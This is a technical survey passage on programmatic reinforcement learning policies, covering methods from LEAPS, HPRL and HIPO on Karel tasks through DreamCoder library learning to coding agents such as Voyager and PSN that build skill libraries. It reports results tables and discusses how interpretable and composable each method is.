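Changing one word of a program can change its behaviour completely, so it is hard to improve a program in small steps. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid this problem with a method called LEAPS. It represents each program as a list of 256 numbers, chosen so that programs with similar lists behave similarly.

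To learn this representation, Trivedi and colleagues generated 50,000 random programs with no task in mind. The longest had 44 tokens, which are words such as `while` or `move`. One network, the encoder, turns a program into numbers, and another, the decoder, turns the numbers back into a program. Training rewards the decoder for reproducing the text and also for reproducing the behaviour, which it measures by

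$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\left[\hat a_1 = a_1, \dots, \hat a_t = a_t\right]$$

Here $a_t$ and $\hat a_t$ are the actions of the original and the reproduced program at step $t$, and $N$ is the length of the longer run. Two programs that first differ at the seventh of ten steps score 0.6. "Repeat twice: move" and "move, move" score 1, although their text differs. A third network learns to predict a program's actions from its numbers and the current state of the grid, which also brings programs with similar behaviour closer together.

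For each new task, LEAPS searches these numbers with the cross-entropy method:

1. Pick a random list of numbers and make several copies with noise added.
2. Decode each copy into a program, run it and record its return.
3. Average the lists that earned the most.
4. Repeat from that average until the return stops improving.

The encoder and decoder are opaque, but the agent doesn't need them once the search is over. The result is an ordinary short program that people can edit. Trivedi and colleagues asked three volunteers to repair programs that had performed poorly on three of the tasks, and three edits raised the reward by 97% on average.

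LEAPS solved two of the six tasks, StairClimber and Maze, and scored lowest on CleanHouse (0.18). A network that learned to write programs one token at a time, directly from reward, did worse than LEAPS on all six tasks. In a separate test, this network tended to write long lists of actions instead of loops. Trivedi and colleagues think this is because actions bring some reward immediately, whereas a loop brings none until the network has written the whole loop.

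### HPRL: a reward for each program

Liu and colleagues identified two limits of LEAPS. It cannot write programs much longer than the ones its decoder learned from, and it gives each program a single score for the whole run, with no indication of which lines helped. Their own method, HPRL, trains a neural high-level policy to produce five programs in a row:

1. The high-level policy takes in the whole grid and puts out 64 numbers.
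2. A decoder turns them into a program of up to 40 tokens.
3. The program runs until it finishes or has taken 100 actions.
4. The high-level policy receives the reward from that program, takes in the new state of the grid and produces the next program.

Suppose CleanHouse has ten markers, and the first three programs collect three, none and five of them. LEAPS would record a single reward of 0.8 for the whole run, while HPRL would record 0.3, 0 and 0.5. The second program may still have been useful, for example if it took the agent into the room where the third found its markers. HPRL allows for this by including later rewards in each program's return. With a discount factor of 0.99 per program, the three returns are about 0.79, 0.50 and 0.50, so the second program gets credit for the markers collected after it. When Liu and colleagues withheld all reward until the fifth program had finished,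 HPRL learned more slowly on both tasks they tried. HPRL still gives each program only one score, which is shared by up to 40 tokens.

HPRL scored 1.00 on all six original tasks, including CleanHouse. On DoorKey it scored 0.50, the same as the best of 1,000 random programs. A likely reason is that DoorKey gives reward at so few points. After the agent picks up the key, it gets nothing more until it puts the key on the target, however close it comes.

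To test longer programs, Liu and colleagues had both methods imitate target programs of 25, 50, 75 and 100 tokens. A score of 1 meant that the agent passed through exactly the same states as it did under the target program.

| Method | 25 | 50 | 75 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| HPRL | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.26 |

At length 100, HPRL scored 0.26, twice as high as LEAPS but still a poor imitation of the target. Length was no longer the obstacle, because five programs of 40 tokens can more than cover a target of 100. The targets were plain lists of actions, so this experiment doesn't show whether HPRL can produce long programs with complicated logic.

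### A policy or a record of one episode

Liu and colleagues print the five programs one after another and present them as a single long program that solves the task. But the high-level policy chooses each program based on the current grid, and it may choose differently from another starting position. The printed text records one episode, so it may not work as a policy by itself.

For Maze it might, because the printed program is one loop that continues until the agent reaches a marker. For Seeder it almost certainly would not. All five programs there are lists of actions with no loops or sensors, and the last three are identical:

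```
put_marker(); move()
put_marker(); move()
put_marker(); move()
put_marker(); move()
turn_right(); move()
put_marker(); move()
turn_right(); move()
```

An agent that followed this text from a different square could easily walk into a wall or put a second marker on the same square, which ends the episode. Only the neural network can respond to the grid, and the printed text doesn't include the network. Someone who has read all five programs knows what the agent did once but can't predict what it will do next time.

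### Hill climbing without a learned space

Carvalho and colleagues questioned whether the learned space was helping, so they tried hill climbing on the program text itself. Their method starts with a random program and makes 250 variants, each with one part deleted and regrown at random. If the best variant improves the return, the method moves to it. Otherwise, it restarts from a new random program. It stops after evaluating a million programs. They also searched a learned space like LEAPS's using a different method that keeps several of the best candidates at each round instead of averaging them.

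| Method | CleanHouse | DoorKey | OneStroke | Seeder | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAPS | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| HPRL | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.28 |
| Learned space, several candidates kept | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.26 |
| Hill climbing on text | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.65 |

These results greatly weaken the case for HPRL. A better search found single programs that did just as well on CleanHouse, where HPRL's improvement had looked like a benefit of composition. Hill climbing also beat HPRL on every Karel-Hard task, using programs of at most 45 tokens. LEAPS had about the same limit, so program length was evidently not what held it back on these tasks. A hill-climbed program is also the entire policy, with no network choosing what comes next.

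Carvalho and colleagues found that a small change to a program's text alters its behaviour about as little as a small step in the learned space does, but searches in the learned space got stuck more often. That space contains programs that score above 0.50 on DoorKey, but the searches never reached them. Even in searches over program text, few random starting points led to a program that delivered the key, so hill climbing depended on many attempts.

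### HIPO: choosing programs that work together

Longer tasks are a better test of composition, because a short program may not be able to keep track of several stages. Lin, Lee and colleagues (2024) designed the Karel-Long tasks for this purpose in *Hierarchical Programmatic Option Framework*. In Seesaw, the agent collects markers from two rooms in turn. In Up-N-Down, it collects them from above and below a staircase. In Farmer, it fills the grid with markers, collects them all and starts again. In Inf-DoorKey, it picks up and puts down markers in a circuit of four rooms, and each success opens the way to the next room. In Inf-Harvester, it collects markers that keep growing back.

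Their method, HIPO, first finds a fixed set of three or five programs to use as options. It then trains a neural high-level policy to choose the next program based on the current grid and the program that just finished. Because the set is fixed, a person can read every program before the agent runs.

HIPO finds the programs one at a time with the cross-entropy method in a LEAPS-style space, but scores each candidate differently:

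$$G = \text{diversity} \times \frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D} R_i$$

To compute the sum, HIPO runs $D$ random sequences that mix the candidate with the programs it has already chosen. $R_i$ is the average reward per program in sequence $i$. Mixing the programs tests the candidate from states that other programs leave behind, which testing it alone would miss. The diversity factor depends on how closely the direction of the candidate's vector matches that of its nearest predecessor. It is 0.27 for a duplicate, 0.50 for an orthogonal vector and 0.73 for an exact opposite.

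This score is only a rough guide to a program's usefulness. A weak candidate can score well because of rewards earned by the programs around it, and the random sequences may differ greatly from those the trained high-level policy will choose.

The next table gives average scores over five runs.

| Method | Seesaw | Up-N-Down | Farmer | Inf-DoorKey | Inf-Harvester |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIPO | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
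| HIPO without compatibility | 0.28 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| HIPO without diversity | 0.23 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| HIPO's programs in random order | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.15 |
| Neural network | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.74 |
| HPRL | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.45 |
| Hill climbing | 0.22 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.88 |

HIPO beat hill climbing by a wide margin on four of the five tasks, which is better evidence for composition than any of HPRL's results. Testing programs together mattered most on Farmer, where the score fell from 0.62 to 0.03 without it. The comparison with HPRL is less informative because HPRL runs only five programs per episode and these tasks need thousands of actions. The neural network was also at a disadvantage because it took in the whole grid. Rajabpour and colleagues found that networks did much better on other Karel tasks when given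 a few local sensors instead.

On Inf-Harvester, hill climbing did better than HIPO with one short program. The agent does the same thing throughout that task, so switching between programs helps little. Among the Karel-Hard tasks, HIPO solved DoorKey but scored only 0.62 on OneStroke and 0.36 on Snake, where a neural network scored 0.89 and 0.67. HIPO's scores on OneStroke and Snake match those of the best single programs from its search, so combining programs apparently added nothing on those two tasks.

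When Lin and colleagues made Farmer up to 16 times longer without retraining, HIPO maintained its performance much better than the other methods. Its longest run lasted 48,000 steps.

### How much the high-level policy hides

With the programs in random order, HIPO scored almost nothing. This may be partly because episodes ended early. If the random version can also choose to end the episode, then with a set of three programs it will make only three program runs on average before stopping. But the order clearly matters a great deal, and in HIPO a neural network determines it.

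In one Inf-DoorKey episode, the agent moved through the four rooms by running programs 5, 3, 5, 3, 1, 4, 4, 2, 5, 4 and 5. According to Lin and colleagues, programs 1 and 5 pick up markers, programs 3, 4 and 5 put them down, and program 2 moves between rooms. Because program 5 has two jobs, a reader who sees the network choose it can't tell from its number which one it will do. The search rewarded programs for being useful in combination, but not for having a single, nameable purpose.

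Lin and colleagues describe HIPO as only partially interpretable for this reason. To make the high-level policy easier to read, they extracted a state machine from it after training. They compressed each view of the grid into a short code, recorded which program the network chose for each combination of code and previous program, and merged the entries they could. The resulting diagram shows when the agent switches programs.

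The diagram for Inf-Harvester has four codes, the one for Inf-DoorKey has 11 and the one for Farmer has 31. The codes have labels like "O17", so a reader has to work out which situations each one covers. Shorter codes give a simpler diagram but can lower performance. Lin and colleagues acknowledge this trade-off, but don't report the extracted machines' scores or how often the machines select the same program as the network. Without these measurements, the diagrams are a plausible summary of the high-level policy but can't replace it.

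### A readable program over neural components

HPRL and HIPO have readable components and a neural network that chooses between them. Qiu and Zhu (2022), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning without Oracles*, did the opposite. They first trained four neural networks to move a simulated four-legged robot up, down, left and right. They then learned a program that combines these primitives to get through a maze with three possible goals:

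```
if f1(position, goal) > 0:
    0.95*up + 0.05*left
elif f2(position, goal) > 0:
    0.95*left + 0.05*right
else:
    0.13*down + 0.87*right
```

The functions `f1` and `f2` are weighted sums of six quantities, including the coordinates of the robot and the goal. When the goal is on the right, the robot mostly goes up at first and then turns right. In Qureshi and colleagues' robot, a neural network recalculates the mixture of movements at every step, whereas this program has only three mixtures and shows when each one applies.

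The `if` statements are less definite than they look. Qiu and Zhu used a smooth version so that they could train the program by gradient descent:

$$\text{action} = \sigma(f_1)\,A + (1 - \sigma(f_1))\,B$$

where $A$ is the first branch, $B$ is the rest of the program and $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. If $f_1$ is 1, the robot's action is 73% from the first branch and 27% from the others. Someone who reads the `if` literally will be right when $f_1$ is far from zero, but not near the boundary.

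Qiu and Zhu's method, π-PRL, also learns the structure of the program. In Hu and colleagues' later comparison, its maze score fell sharply when it had to select a single program.

A mixture of movements doesn't help much if the robot has to move away from the goal before it can reach it, as in a maze with a long wall in the way. Qiu and Zhu added a planner for this. An expert supplies a coarse map and a specification of the primitives, under which each step moves the robot by at most one map square in each direction. A constraint solver uses these to find a route, and a learned program follows it by combining the primitives. The specification lets the planner ignore how the networks move the robot's legs. But a person wrote the specification, and the plan is only as reliable as the networks' ability to satisfy it.

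### Starting from a language model's program

The Karel methods described so far all begin with random programs. In *Synthesizing Programmatic Reinforcement Learning Policies with Large Language Model Guided Search*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2024) began instead with programs written by GPT-4. This language model is good at programming, but its training data probably included little code in this version of Karel. They described the task and the rules in English, asked for a Python program and converted it to Karel. For Snake, 99% of the resulting programs were valid, compared with 30% when they asked for Karel code directly.

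Valid programs were not necessarily good ones. The best program from each batch averaged 0.63 on DoorKey, 0.29 on CleanHouse and 0.09 on Snake. Liu, Yu and colleagues therefore used the programs as starting points for hill climbing. They also changed the number of variants $k$ during the search:

$$\log_2 k = (1 - r)\log_2 32 + r\log_2 2048$$

As $r$ goes from 0 to 1, $k$ rises from 32 through 256 to 2,048. The search uses little computation per step at first, when a good starting program may need only a small repair, and widens if the narrower search fails.

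On DoorKey, this method converged after about 500,000 evaluations, while ordinary hill climbing had not converged after a million. In the example that Liu, Yu and colleagues examined, GPT-4's program already had separate stages for finding the key and finding the target, but it navigated the rooms poorly, which hill climbing fixed. The division into stages, which HPRL had failed to learn from reward, came from the English description and GPT-4's general knowledge.

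Asking GPT-4 to revise its own programs helped for about two rounds and then made little difference, even when the researchers showed it what the agent had done. This is weak evidence about today's language models, which are far better at programming. A model may also have seen solutions to a popular benchmark. Liu, Yu and colleagues checked for this and concluded that it did not explain their results. *InnateCoder* (2025), which also takes Karel programs from a GPT model, warns that the model may have trained on Karel programs found online.

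The choice of benchmark limits what newer experiments can show about composition. *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies* (2026) trains a decision transformer, a network that generates sequences likely to earn a given return, on the 50,000 programs from LEAPS and compares it with LEAPS on the six original Karel tasks. Hill climbing already solves all six tasks with single programs, so results on them can't show whether a new method is better at composition.

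Another limitation is that programs in this language can't define any function except `run()`, so Liu, Yu and colleagues had to instruct GPT-4 not to define others. Both stages of DoorKey require the agent to search a room for a marker, so the program has to contain the search twice, and hill climbing has to repair each copy separately.

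## Where reusable subroutines come from

A language with named subroutines would let both stages of DoorKey share one search routine, but a person or an algorithm first has to decide that "search the room" is worth naming. A person chose the subroutines in the taxi and mail-robot programs. When an algorithm constructs the options instead, Klissarov and colleagues call the process option discovery.

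The main difficulty is the number of candidate subroutines. A Karel program of 45 tokens contains 1,035 unbroken stretches of text, and there are nearly ten trillion ways to choose five of them. *Prospective Compression in Human Abstraction Learning* (Hernandez Cano, Zareski and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even the single most useful part for a set of programs is NP-complete, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore need a way to narrow down the candidates.

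### Compressing programs that already work

If several solutions contain the same code, giving that code a name makes all of them shorter. Suppose the solutions to some Karel tasks contain this search:

```
while no_marker_here():
    if front_is_clear():
        move()
    else:
        turn_left()
```

Ignoring punctuation, it has seven tokens. Defining it as a subroutine takes eight (seven for the body and one for the name), and each call takes one. If the search appears only once, naming it lengthens the total from seven tokens to nine. If it appears twice, the total falls from 14 to ten. In general, naming a fragment of $s$ tokens that appears $k$ times saves

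$$ks - (s + 1 + k) = (k-1)(s-1) - 2$$

tokens. A two-token fragment has to appear four times before it is worth naming.

The fragment that saves the most tokens is not always one that a person would name. Suppose the search appears three times, each time after `turn_right()`. Naming the search alone saves 10 tokens, while naming "turn right, then search" saves 12. Compression also doesn't ensure that a fragment's name describes what it does. This is the same search that made `fetch_key` miss keys in the middle of the room. If the markers in the solved tasks all lay along walls, compression would still add the fragment to the library, but `find_marker` would be a misleading name for it.

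Ellis, Wong and colleagues (2020), in *DreamCoder*, built a system that learns a library in this way. Each of its tasks consists of a few examples, such as some lists and their sorted versions, and the system has to write a program that fits them. It repeats three phases:

1. **Wake.** Search for programs that solve the tasks, starting with those that a neural network rates as most probable.
2. **Abstraction.** Add fragments to the library as long as they reduce the combined length of the library and the solutions.
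3. **Dreaming.** Train the neural network to predict solutions, using both the solved tasks and new tasks made by running random programs from the library.

DreamCoder's abstraction phase rewrites programs to find parts they share, even when those parts don't appear as repeated text. For example, one program might double every number in a list and another might subtract one from every number. When both are written recursively from basic operations, DreamCoder has to rewrite them to expose the shared part, which is `map`, a standard routine that applies any function to every item in a list. There are about $10^{14}$ ways to rewrite the programs in this example. DreamCoder stores them all in a compact structure with a million nodes, which takes minutes to compute.

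Later subroutines build on earlier ones. From a set of list problems, DreamCoder learned a routine for filtering a list, used it to find the largest number, used that to find the $n$th largest, and finally used that to sort. The sorting program needs five calls, compared with 32 in the original language. Ellis and colleagues estimate that a brute-force search for the 32-call version would take over $10^{72}$ years. On 108 text-editing problems, with ten minutes for each, DreamCoder solved 3.7% before learning and 79.6% afterwards.

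The experiment closest to reinforcement learning had 107 tasks in which a program moves a simulated hand to copy a tower of blocks. DreamCoder learned a library that included arches, staircases and bridges of adjustable size, which Ellis and colleagues compare to options. It solved nearly all the towers it had not trained on, while versions without the library or the neural network solved at most 60%. However, each program is a plan for one known tower, so it does not have to respond to unexpected events as a policy does.

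Compression also needs existing solutions. In DoorKey, a search that never delivers the key has no working second stage to compress. Past solutions may also be a poor guide to future tasks. Hernandez Cano and colleagues asked 60 people to build a series of patterns from simple shapes and let them save any intermediate pattern for later use. In one experiment, each group of four patterns shared a hidden building block. What people chose to save was consistent with the theory that they were anticipating later patterns, and methods that only compress past solutions could not explain these choices.

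### Salvaging parts of programs that fail

A program that fails as a whole can still contain good parts. Moraes and Lelis (2024), in *Searching for Programmatic Policies in Semantic Spaces*, collected such parts in MicroRTS, a strategy game in which two players gather resources, train units and fight. They ran a hill-climbing search on one map and kept every program the search evaluated. They cut these programs into pieces at every point the grammar allows, ran each piece in 400 game states and recorded its actions. They kept only one of any pieces that produced the same actions in all 400 states.

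On a new map, the search changes its current program by replacing a random part. It uses a piece from the library 80% of the time and random code otherwise. Library pieces make a change more likely to affect the program's behavior. When Moraes and Lelis used only random code, 19% of the changed programs behaved exactly like the original, compared with 1% when they used only library pieces. On five of six maps, searching with the library produced stronger policies for the same number of games, even compared with a search that started from the finished policy for the first map.

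The resulting policies had win rates of 63% and 74% against two competition-winning programs written by people, and 83% against a winning neural network. However, developers had prepared these opponents for only two of the six maps. On the smaller of those two, the library-based policies had a win rate of 41% against the neural network.

*InnateCoder* gets its pieces from a language model before the agent has played. For each Karel task, the researchers asked GPT-4o for 100 programs, split them into pieces, removed those with duplicate behaviour and ran a similar search. The table shows average returns after 100,000 episodes, a much smaller budget than Carvalho and colleagues used for hill climbing.

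| Method | CleanHouse | DoorKey | OneStroke | Seeder | Snake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPRL | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Hill climbing | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| InnateCoder | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.39 |

GPT-4o's complete programs performed poorly on every task, so the benefit came from recombining their parts. On DoorKey, InnateCoder still scored only about what an agent gets for picking up the key. Using pieces cut from random programs worked better than plain hill climbing on DoorKey and Seeder but worse in MicroRTS, where useful pieces are presumably harder to produce by chance.

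In one finished MicroRTS policy, 8 of the 14 lines came from four library pieces. One piece means roughly "train up to three workers" and another "attack the closest enemy". They are easy to name, largely because the game's DSL already has commands for training and attacking. The library helps the search, but the search pastes pieces into the program instead of calling them by name. The result is one flat program, without subroutines that a reader could learn once and recognise later.

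A system can also store parts without using them. *Library Learning Doesn't* (2024) examined two language-model systems for mathematical problems, TroVE and LEGO-Prover, and found that neither directly reused the tools it had stored. *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025) suggests that the improvements credited to such libraries may come from extra computation. There is better evidence that InnateCoder uses its parts. In ten MicroRTS runs, an average of 63% of them appeared in at least one of the best policies found during training.

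### Extracting options from a neural network

Alikhasi and Lelis (2024), in *Unveiling Options with Neural Decomposition*, found a way to divide a trained network into simpler policies. They used networks of ReLUs, a common type of neuron that passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Fixing some neurons "on", so they always pass on their input, or "off", so they always output zero, produces a simpler policy.

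Their example has two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, two hidden neurons and two possible actions. With both neurons off, the action probabilities are the same in every state. With the first on and the second off, the probability of one action is $\sigma(-2x_1 - x_2)$, where $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Each neuron can be on, off or left alone, so a network with one layer of $d$ hidden neurons contains $3^d$ of these sub-policies, which is nine in the example and about 3.5 billion for 20 neurons.

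Alikhasi and Lelis turn each sub-policy into options that run for a fixed number of steps. To choose among them, they consider how long an agent choosing at random would take to reproduce successful runs on other training tasks. If a run has $T$ steps and requires $M$ decisions, and the agent has $A$ basic actions and $n$ options, the expected number of steps is

$$T\,(A+n)^M$$

Adding an option increases $n$ but may reduce $M$. In one episode in a four-room grid, the learned options reduced the number of decisions from 39 to ten. With three basic actions and, say, five options, the second factor would fall from $3^{39}$ (about $4 \times 10^{18}$) to $8^{10}$ (about a billion). The method keeps adding the option that lowers the total most and stops when none lowers it.

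The networks were trained on three 9 × 9 grids with one wall each, and the options extracted from them were tested on a 19 × 19 grid with four rooms. When the start and goal were in rooms that did not adjoin, only the agent with the extracted options learned an optimal policy. Options made from whole networks worked well when the start and goal shared a room but not in this harder case, so decomposing the networks helped. The networks had to be small enough for the researchers to examine every sub-policy.

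An option selected this way may be useful to the agent but hard for a person to name. In another task, the agent must enter a four-action code to move one square. One learned option enters the full code for a move, such as down or right. Another enters only two actions. Calling it twice can move the agent up, but it can also finish a move left and begin a move up.

### Training a network to divide itself

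Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle (2025), in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules*, instead changed the training so that the network would separate into parts. They gave every neuron a position on a plane and penalised each connection according to its length $d$ and its weight $w$:

$$\log\big((d - 0.95)\,|w| + 1\big)$$

Between neighbouring layers, $d$ ranges from 1 to about 1.41. For a weight of 1, the longest connection is therefore penalized about eight times as much as the shortest. Neurons also swap places during training if this lowers the total penalty. Connections that matter become short, and most of the others disappear.

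A community-detection algorithm then looks for groups of neurons that are more strongly connected to each other than chance would predict. It merges neighbouring groups if this makes them more isolated from the rest or a better match for sets of neurons that are active together.

Soligo and colleagues tested this in MiniGrid, a set of small grid worlds, using networks with two 32-neuron layers that took the coordinates of nearby objects as input. Different modules controlled different directions of movement. The researchers checked this by disabling one module at a time, setting all its weights to −50, and counting the agent's moves over 10,000 episodes. The arrows in the table show the change from the intact network.

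| Task | Disabled module | Share of moves in that direction | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3D grid with obstacles | Forward/backward | 36% → 6% | 77% → 40% |
| 3D grid with obstacles | Left/right | 43% → 6% | 77% → 45% |
| 3D grid with obstacles | Up/down | 21% → 6% | 77% → 53% |
| Find the right key, strong penalty | Up/down | 51% → 2% | 94% → 35% |
| Find the right key, strong penalty | Left/right | 49% → 3% | 94% → 39% |
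| Find the right key, weak penalty | Up/down | 50% → 5% | 99% → 40% |
| Find the right key, weak penalty | Left/right | 50% → 28% | 99% → 16% |

In the first six rows, the modules match their labels well. The label in the last row is much less accurate, because the agent still made 28% of its moves left or right without that module. The match was imperfect in the 3D grid too, where disabling the up/down module also reduced left/right moves from 43% to 23%, although this may be because the agent got stuck moving forward and backward.

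At the penalty strength where the modules first appeared, success rates fell by about 12% in the two obstacle tasks and 1% in the key task. The networks had about 90% fewer parameters, which makes them easier to inspect.

This method comes close to Filan's idea of dividing a trained network in a meaningful way. But a label like "left/right" describes which actions a module controls, not how it decides between left and right. Unlike subroutines, the modules all run at every step, and no other component calls them. In the key task, both modules need to know which key is correct, so they can't be fully separate.

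### When a person supplies the hierarchy

Another approach is to let a person choose the subprograms and have the agent learn only how to use them. *Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (Pierrot, Ligner et al., 2019) does this with a system called AlphaNPI. The user lists the subprograms, specifies which may call which, and writes tests for when each may start and whether it has succeeded. These tests are contracts that the agent must learn to satisfy.

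In one experiment, the agent learned to sort a list using two pointers. Its basic actions moved a pointer one place or swapped the two numbers under the pointers. One of the user's subprograms, `RESET`, returned both pointers to the start. A neural network suggests the next call, and a tree search simulates possible calls before the agent chooses one. The reward is 1 if a subprogram passes its final test and 0 otherwise.

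Training starts with the lowest subprograms and moves up once they work reliably. If a subprogram fails when another calls it, the system discards the whole run, because the caller may have made no mistake. This partly addresses the problem of training several levels at once.

After training on lists of up to seven numbers, the agent sorted 95% of lists of 60 numbers and 40% of lists of 100. When Pierrot and colleagues let the subprograms call themselves, it sorted every list of 100. Without subprograms, an agent trained on lists of up to four numbers sorted only 42% of lists of four and 1% of lists of six.

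A reader can follow each run as a series of named calls, but the network that suggests those calls is opaque. It is also unreliable on its own, and without the tree search both versions sorted only 10% of lists of 100. The agent's success also depends heavily on which parts the user chooses. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle involves moving a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Pierrot, Ligner and colleagues explain in *Towards Compositionality in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an agent that can already move all but one of the disks needs just three steps to finish. Their agent trained on two disks and could then solve the puzzle with any number, but the user had supplied the idea of reducing the puzzle to a smaller one.

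### The cost of a large library

Each new part gives the agent, or the search that writes its program, another choice at every step. Ellis and colleagues describe the difficulty of a search as roughly

$$\text{breadth}^{\text{depth}}$$

where breadth is the number of likely choices at each step and depth is the length of the program. A library reduces depth but increases breadth. In the four-room episode, ten decisions with up to 69 options would be easier to find by chance than 39 decisions with three basic actions. With 70 or more options, they would be harder to find. DreamCoder limits breadth by using its neural network to rank the choices. That network is opaque, but the finished program runs without it.

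A large library did not slow InnateCoder's search. In tests on one MicroRTS map with libraries of 300 to 30,000 pieces, performance improved up to 5,000 pieces and then levelled off. *InnateCoder* suggests that the proportion of useful pieces stays about the same as the library grows, so a random draw is just as likely to find one. But a person would find 5,000 unnamed pieces far harder to work with than the 20 or so routines that DreamCoder learned for lists.

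Many of those pieces may also be near-duplicates. InnateCoder removes a piece only if it gives the same actions as another in all of the several hundred states it samples. "Train up to three workers" and "train up to five workers" would both stay if they gave different actions in just one sampled state. The filter can also wrongly discard a piece that differs from another only in states outside the sample. A programmer would replace the two worker-training pieces with one routine that takes the number of workers as a parameter. DreamCoder's abstraction phase can find such routines, and coding agents can refactor code in the same way.

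## Coding agents that write and maintain skill libraries

A coding agent is a language model that can write a program, run it, read the result and revise the code. Since 2023, researchers have increasingly used coding agents to write both the components of a policy and the code that calls them. In Karel, hill climbing replaces random parts of a program and may need hundreds of thousands of trials, because it doesn't identify which part caused a failure. A coding agent can read the program and a record of its run, guess the cause of the failure and change only the lines involved. It also tends to give its subroutines descriptive names.

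In an early example, Code as Policies (Liang and colleagues, 2023), a language model read an instruction and wrote a Python program that called ready-made functions for finding objects and moving a robot. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CaP-X*, point out that the first such systems relied on functions that people had tailored to the tasks, such as `stack_objs_in_order()`. A program that calls this function is short and readable, but the function contains most of the logic for the task. Fu and colleagues tested 12 language models on seven simulated tasks and found that average success fell steadily as they replaced the tailored functions with lower-level ones, such as those for outlining an object in an image or calculating joint angles.

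Voyager, also from 2023, added a skill library, a stored set of named components that later tasks can reuse. It played Minecraft, a game in which players dig up materials and craft them into tools, and it saved working programs to look up for similar tasks. *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks* (Shi, Yuan and Liu, 2026) describes this library as flat. Voyager could not trace a failure to the skill that caused it, and it did not merge duplicates. When Shi and colleagues ran it with a small open-weight model, almost none of its skills called one another, so a person reading such a library would have to study each program separately.

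### Tracing a failure to one skill

Shi and colleagues built a system in which skills do call one another, the Programmatic Skill Network (PSN). Each skill is a program with parameters, a precondition, a postcondition and links to the skills it calls. Here is an invented example:

```
def make_diamond_pickaxe():
    # requires: two sticks
    # ensures:  a diamond pickaxe
    ensure_resource("diamond", 3)
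    set_up_crafting_table()
    craft("diamond_pickaxe")
```

PSN works backwards from a goal, searching for a skill whose postcondition meets it, then for skills that supply any missing preconditions, and so on. If no existing skill fits, PSN prompts the language model for a plan and a new skill. These conditions are weaker than Dafny's contracts because PSN adjusts them to fit the successes and failures so far.

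Suppose the agent tries to mine diamonds with a stone pickaxe, which in Minecraft destroys the ore and yields nothing. The program then fails at `craft`, although the mistake is inside `ensure_resource`. PSN records the state before and after each call, so the record shows `ensure_resource` returning without any diamonds. The language model uses this record to work out which skills need repair, starting with the top one and moving down through the calls that ran. PSN then repairs those skills from the bottom up and leaves skills that did not run unchanged.

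The language model's diagnosis can be wrong. In one example, it attributed a missing block of obsidian to lava when the pickaxe was the wrong type. PSN handles such errors by running the repaired skill and diagnosing any new failure afresh. In one test, 67% of tasks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded within three.

Repairing a shared skill for one caller may break it for the others. PSN therefore edits reliable skills less often. When the diagnosis calls for a change to a skill, the probability that PSN makes it is

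$$P(\text{edit}) = 0.1 + 0.9\,\sigma\big(5\,(0.6 - V)\big)$$

where $V$ is the skill's success rate minus an allowance for how few times it has run, and $\sigma$ rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The probability is 96% at $V = 0$, 55% at $V = 0.6$ and 21% at $V = 1$. This protects existing callers, but a real fault in a well-tested skill may survive several failures before PSN repairs it.

Shi and colleagues measured how many iterations of this process each system needed to make increasingly advanced items in Minecraft. The table gives the average over successful runs, with the number of those runs in brackets. ADAM plans with 47 skills written by people.

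| Method | Language model | Iron tool | Diamond tool | Obsidian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSN | GPT-5 mini | 22 (6 of 6) | 35 (6 of 6) | 77 (1 of 6) |
| PSN without repairs | GPT-5 mini | 25 (3 of 3) | none (0 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| Voyager, rerun | GPT-5 mini | 34 (6 of 6) | 99 (2 of 6) | none (0 of 6) |
| ADAM | GPT-5 mini | 52 (3 of 3) | 74 (3 of 3) | none (0 of 3) |
| PSN | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 38 (6 of 6) | 49 (6 of 6) | none (0 of 6) |
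| Voyager, rerun | Qwen3-Coder-Next | 60 (4 of 6) | 94 (1 of 6) | none (0 of 6) |

PSN did about as well without repairs as with them for tools up to iron. The version without repairs failed in all three runs to make diamond tools, which need a longer chain of skills in which small faults compound.

PSN also reached diamond tools in every run with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a weaker model. However, repairs that involved several skills passed through an average of 5.0 skills, compared with 2.7 for GPT-5 mini. Only about 15% of the skills had more than one caller, compared with roughly 40% for GPT-5 mini, although the 40% figure comes from a single run. A reader can therefore have many more separate programs to learn in one library than in another that supports the same achievements.

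### Refactoring with a way back

A library that only grows soon fills up with near-duplicates. Refactoring means reorganising code without changing what it does, and PSN attempts it after a skill succeeds. It compares the skill with its callers, the skills it calls and the five most similar skills in the library, looking for five situations:

- If one skill is a special case of another, it becomes a short call to the general one.
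- If a skill repeats work that another skill already does, a call replaces the repeated code.
- If several skills are variations on a theme, PSN writes a general version for them to share.
- If several skills contain the same steps, those steps become a new subskill.
- If two skills do the same thing, PSN merges them.

The first rule would apply to the two MicroRTS components for training workers, one for up to three and the other for up to five. PSN then tests the reorganised library on three recent tasks that use the affected skills, and undoes the change if the success rate drops by more than 20%. This will catch a refactoring that breaks a skill completely, but one that makes a skill fail in a fifth of situations would pass three independent tests about half the time ($0.8^3 \approx 0.51$).

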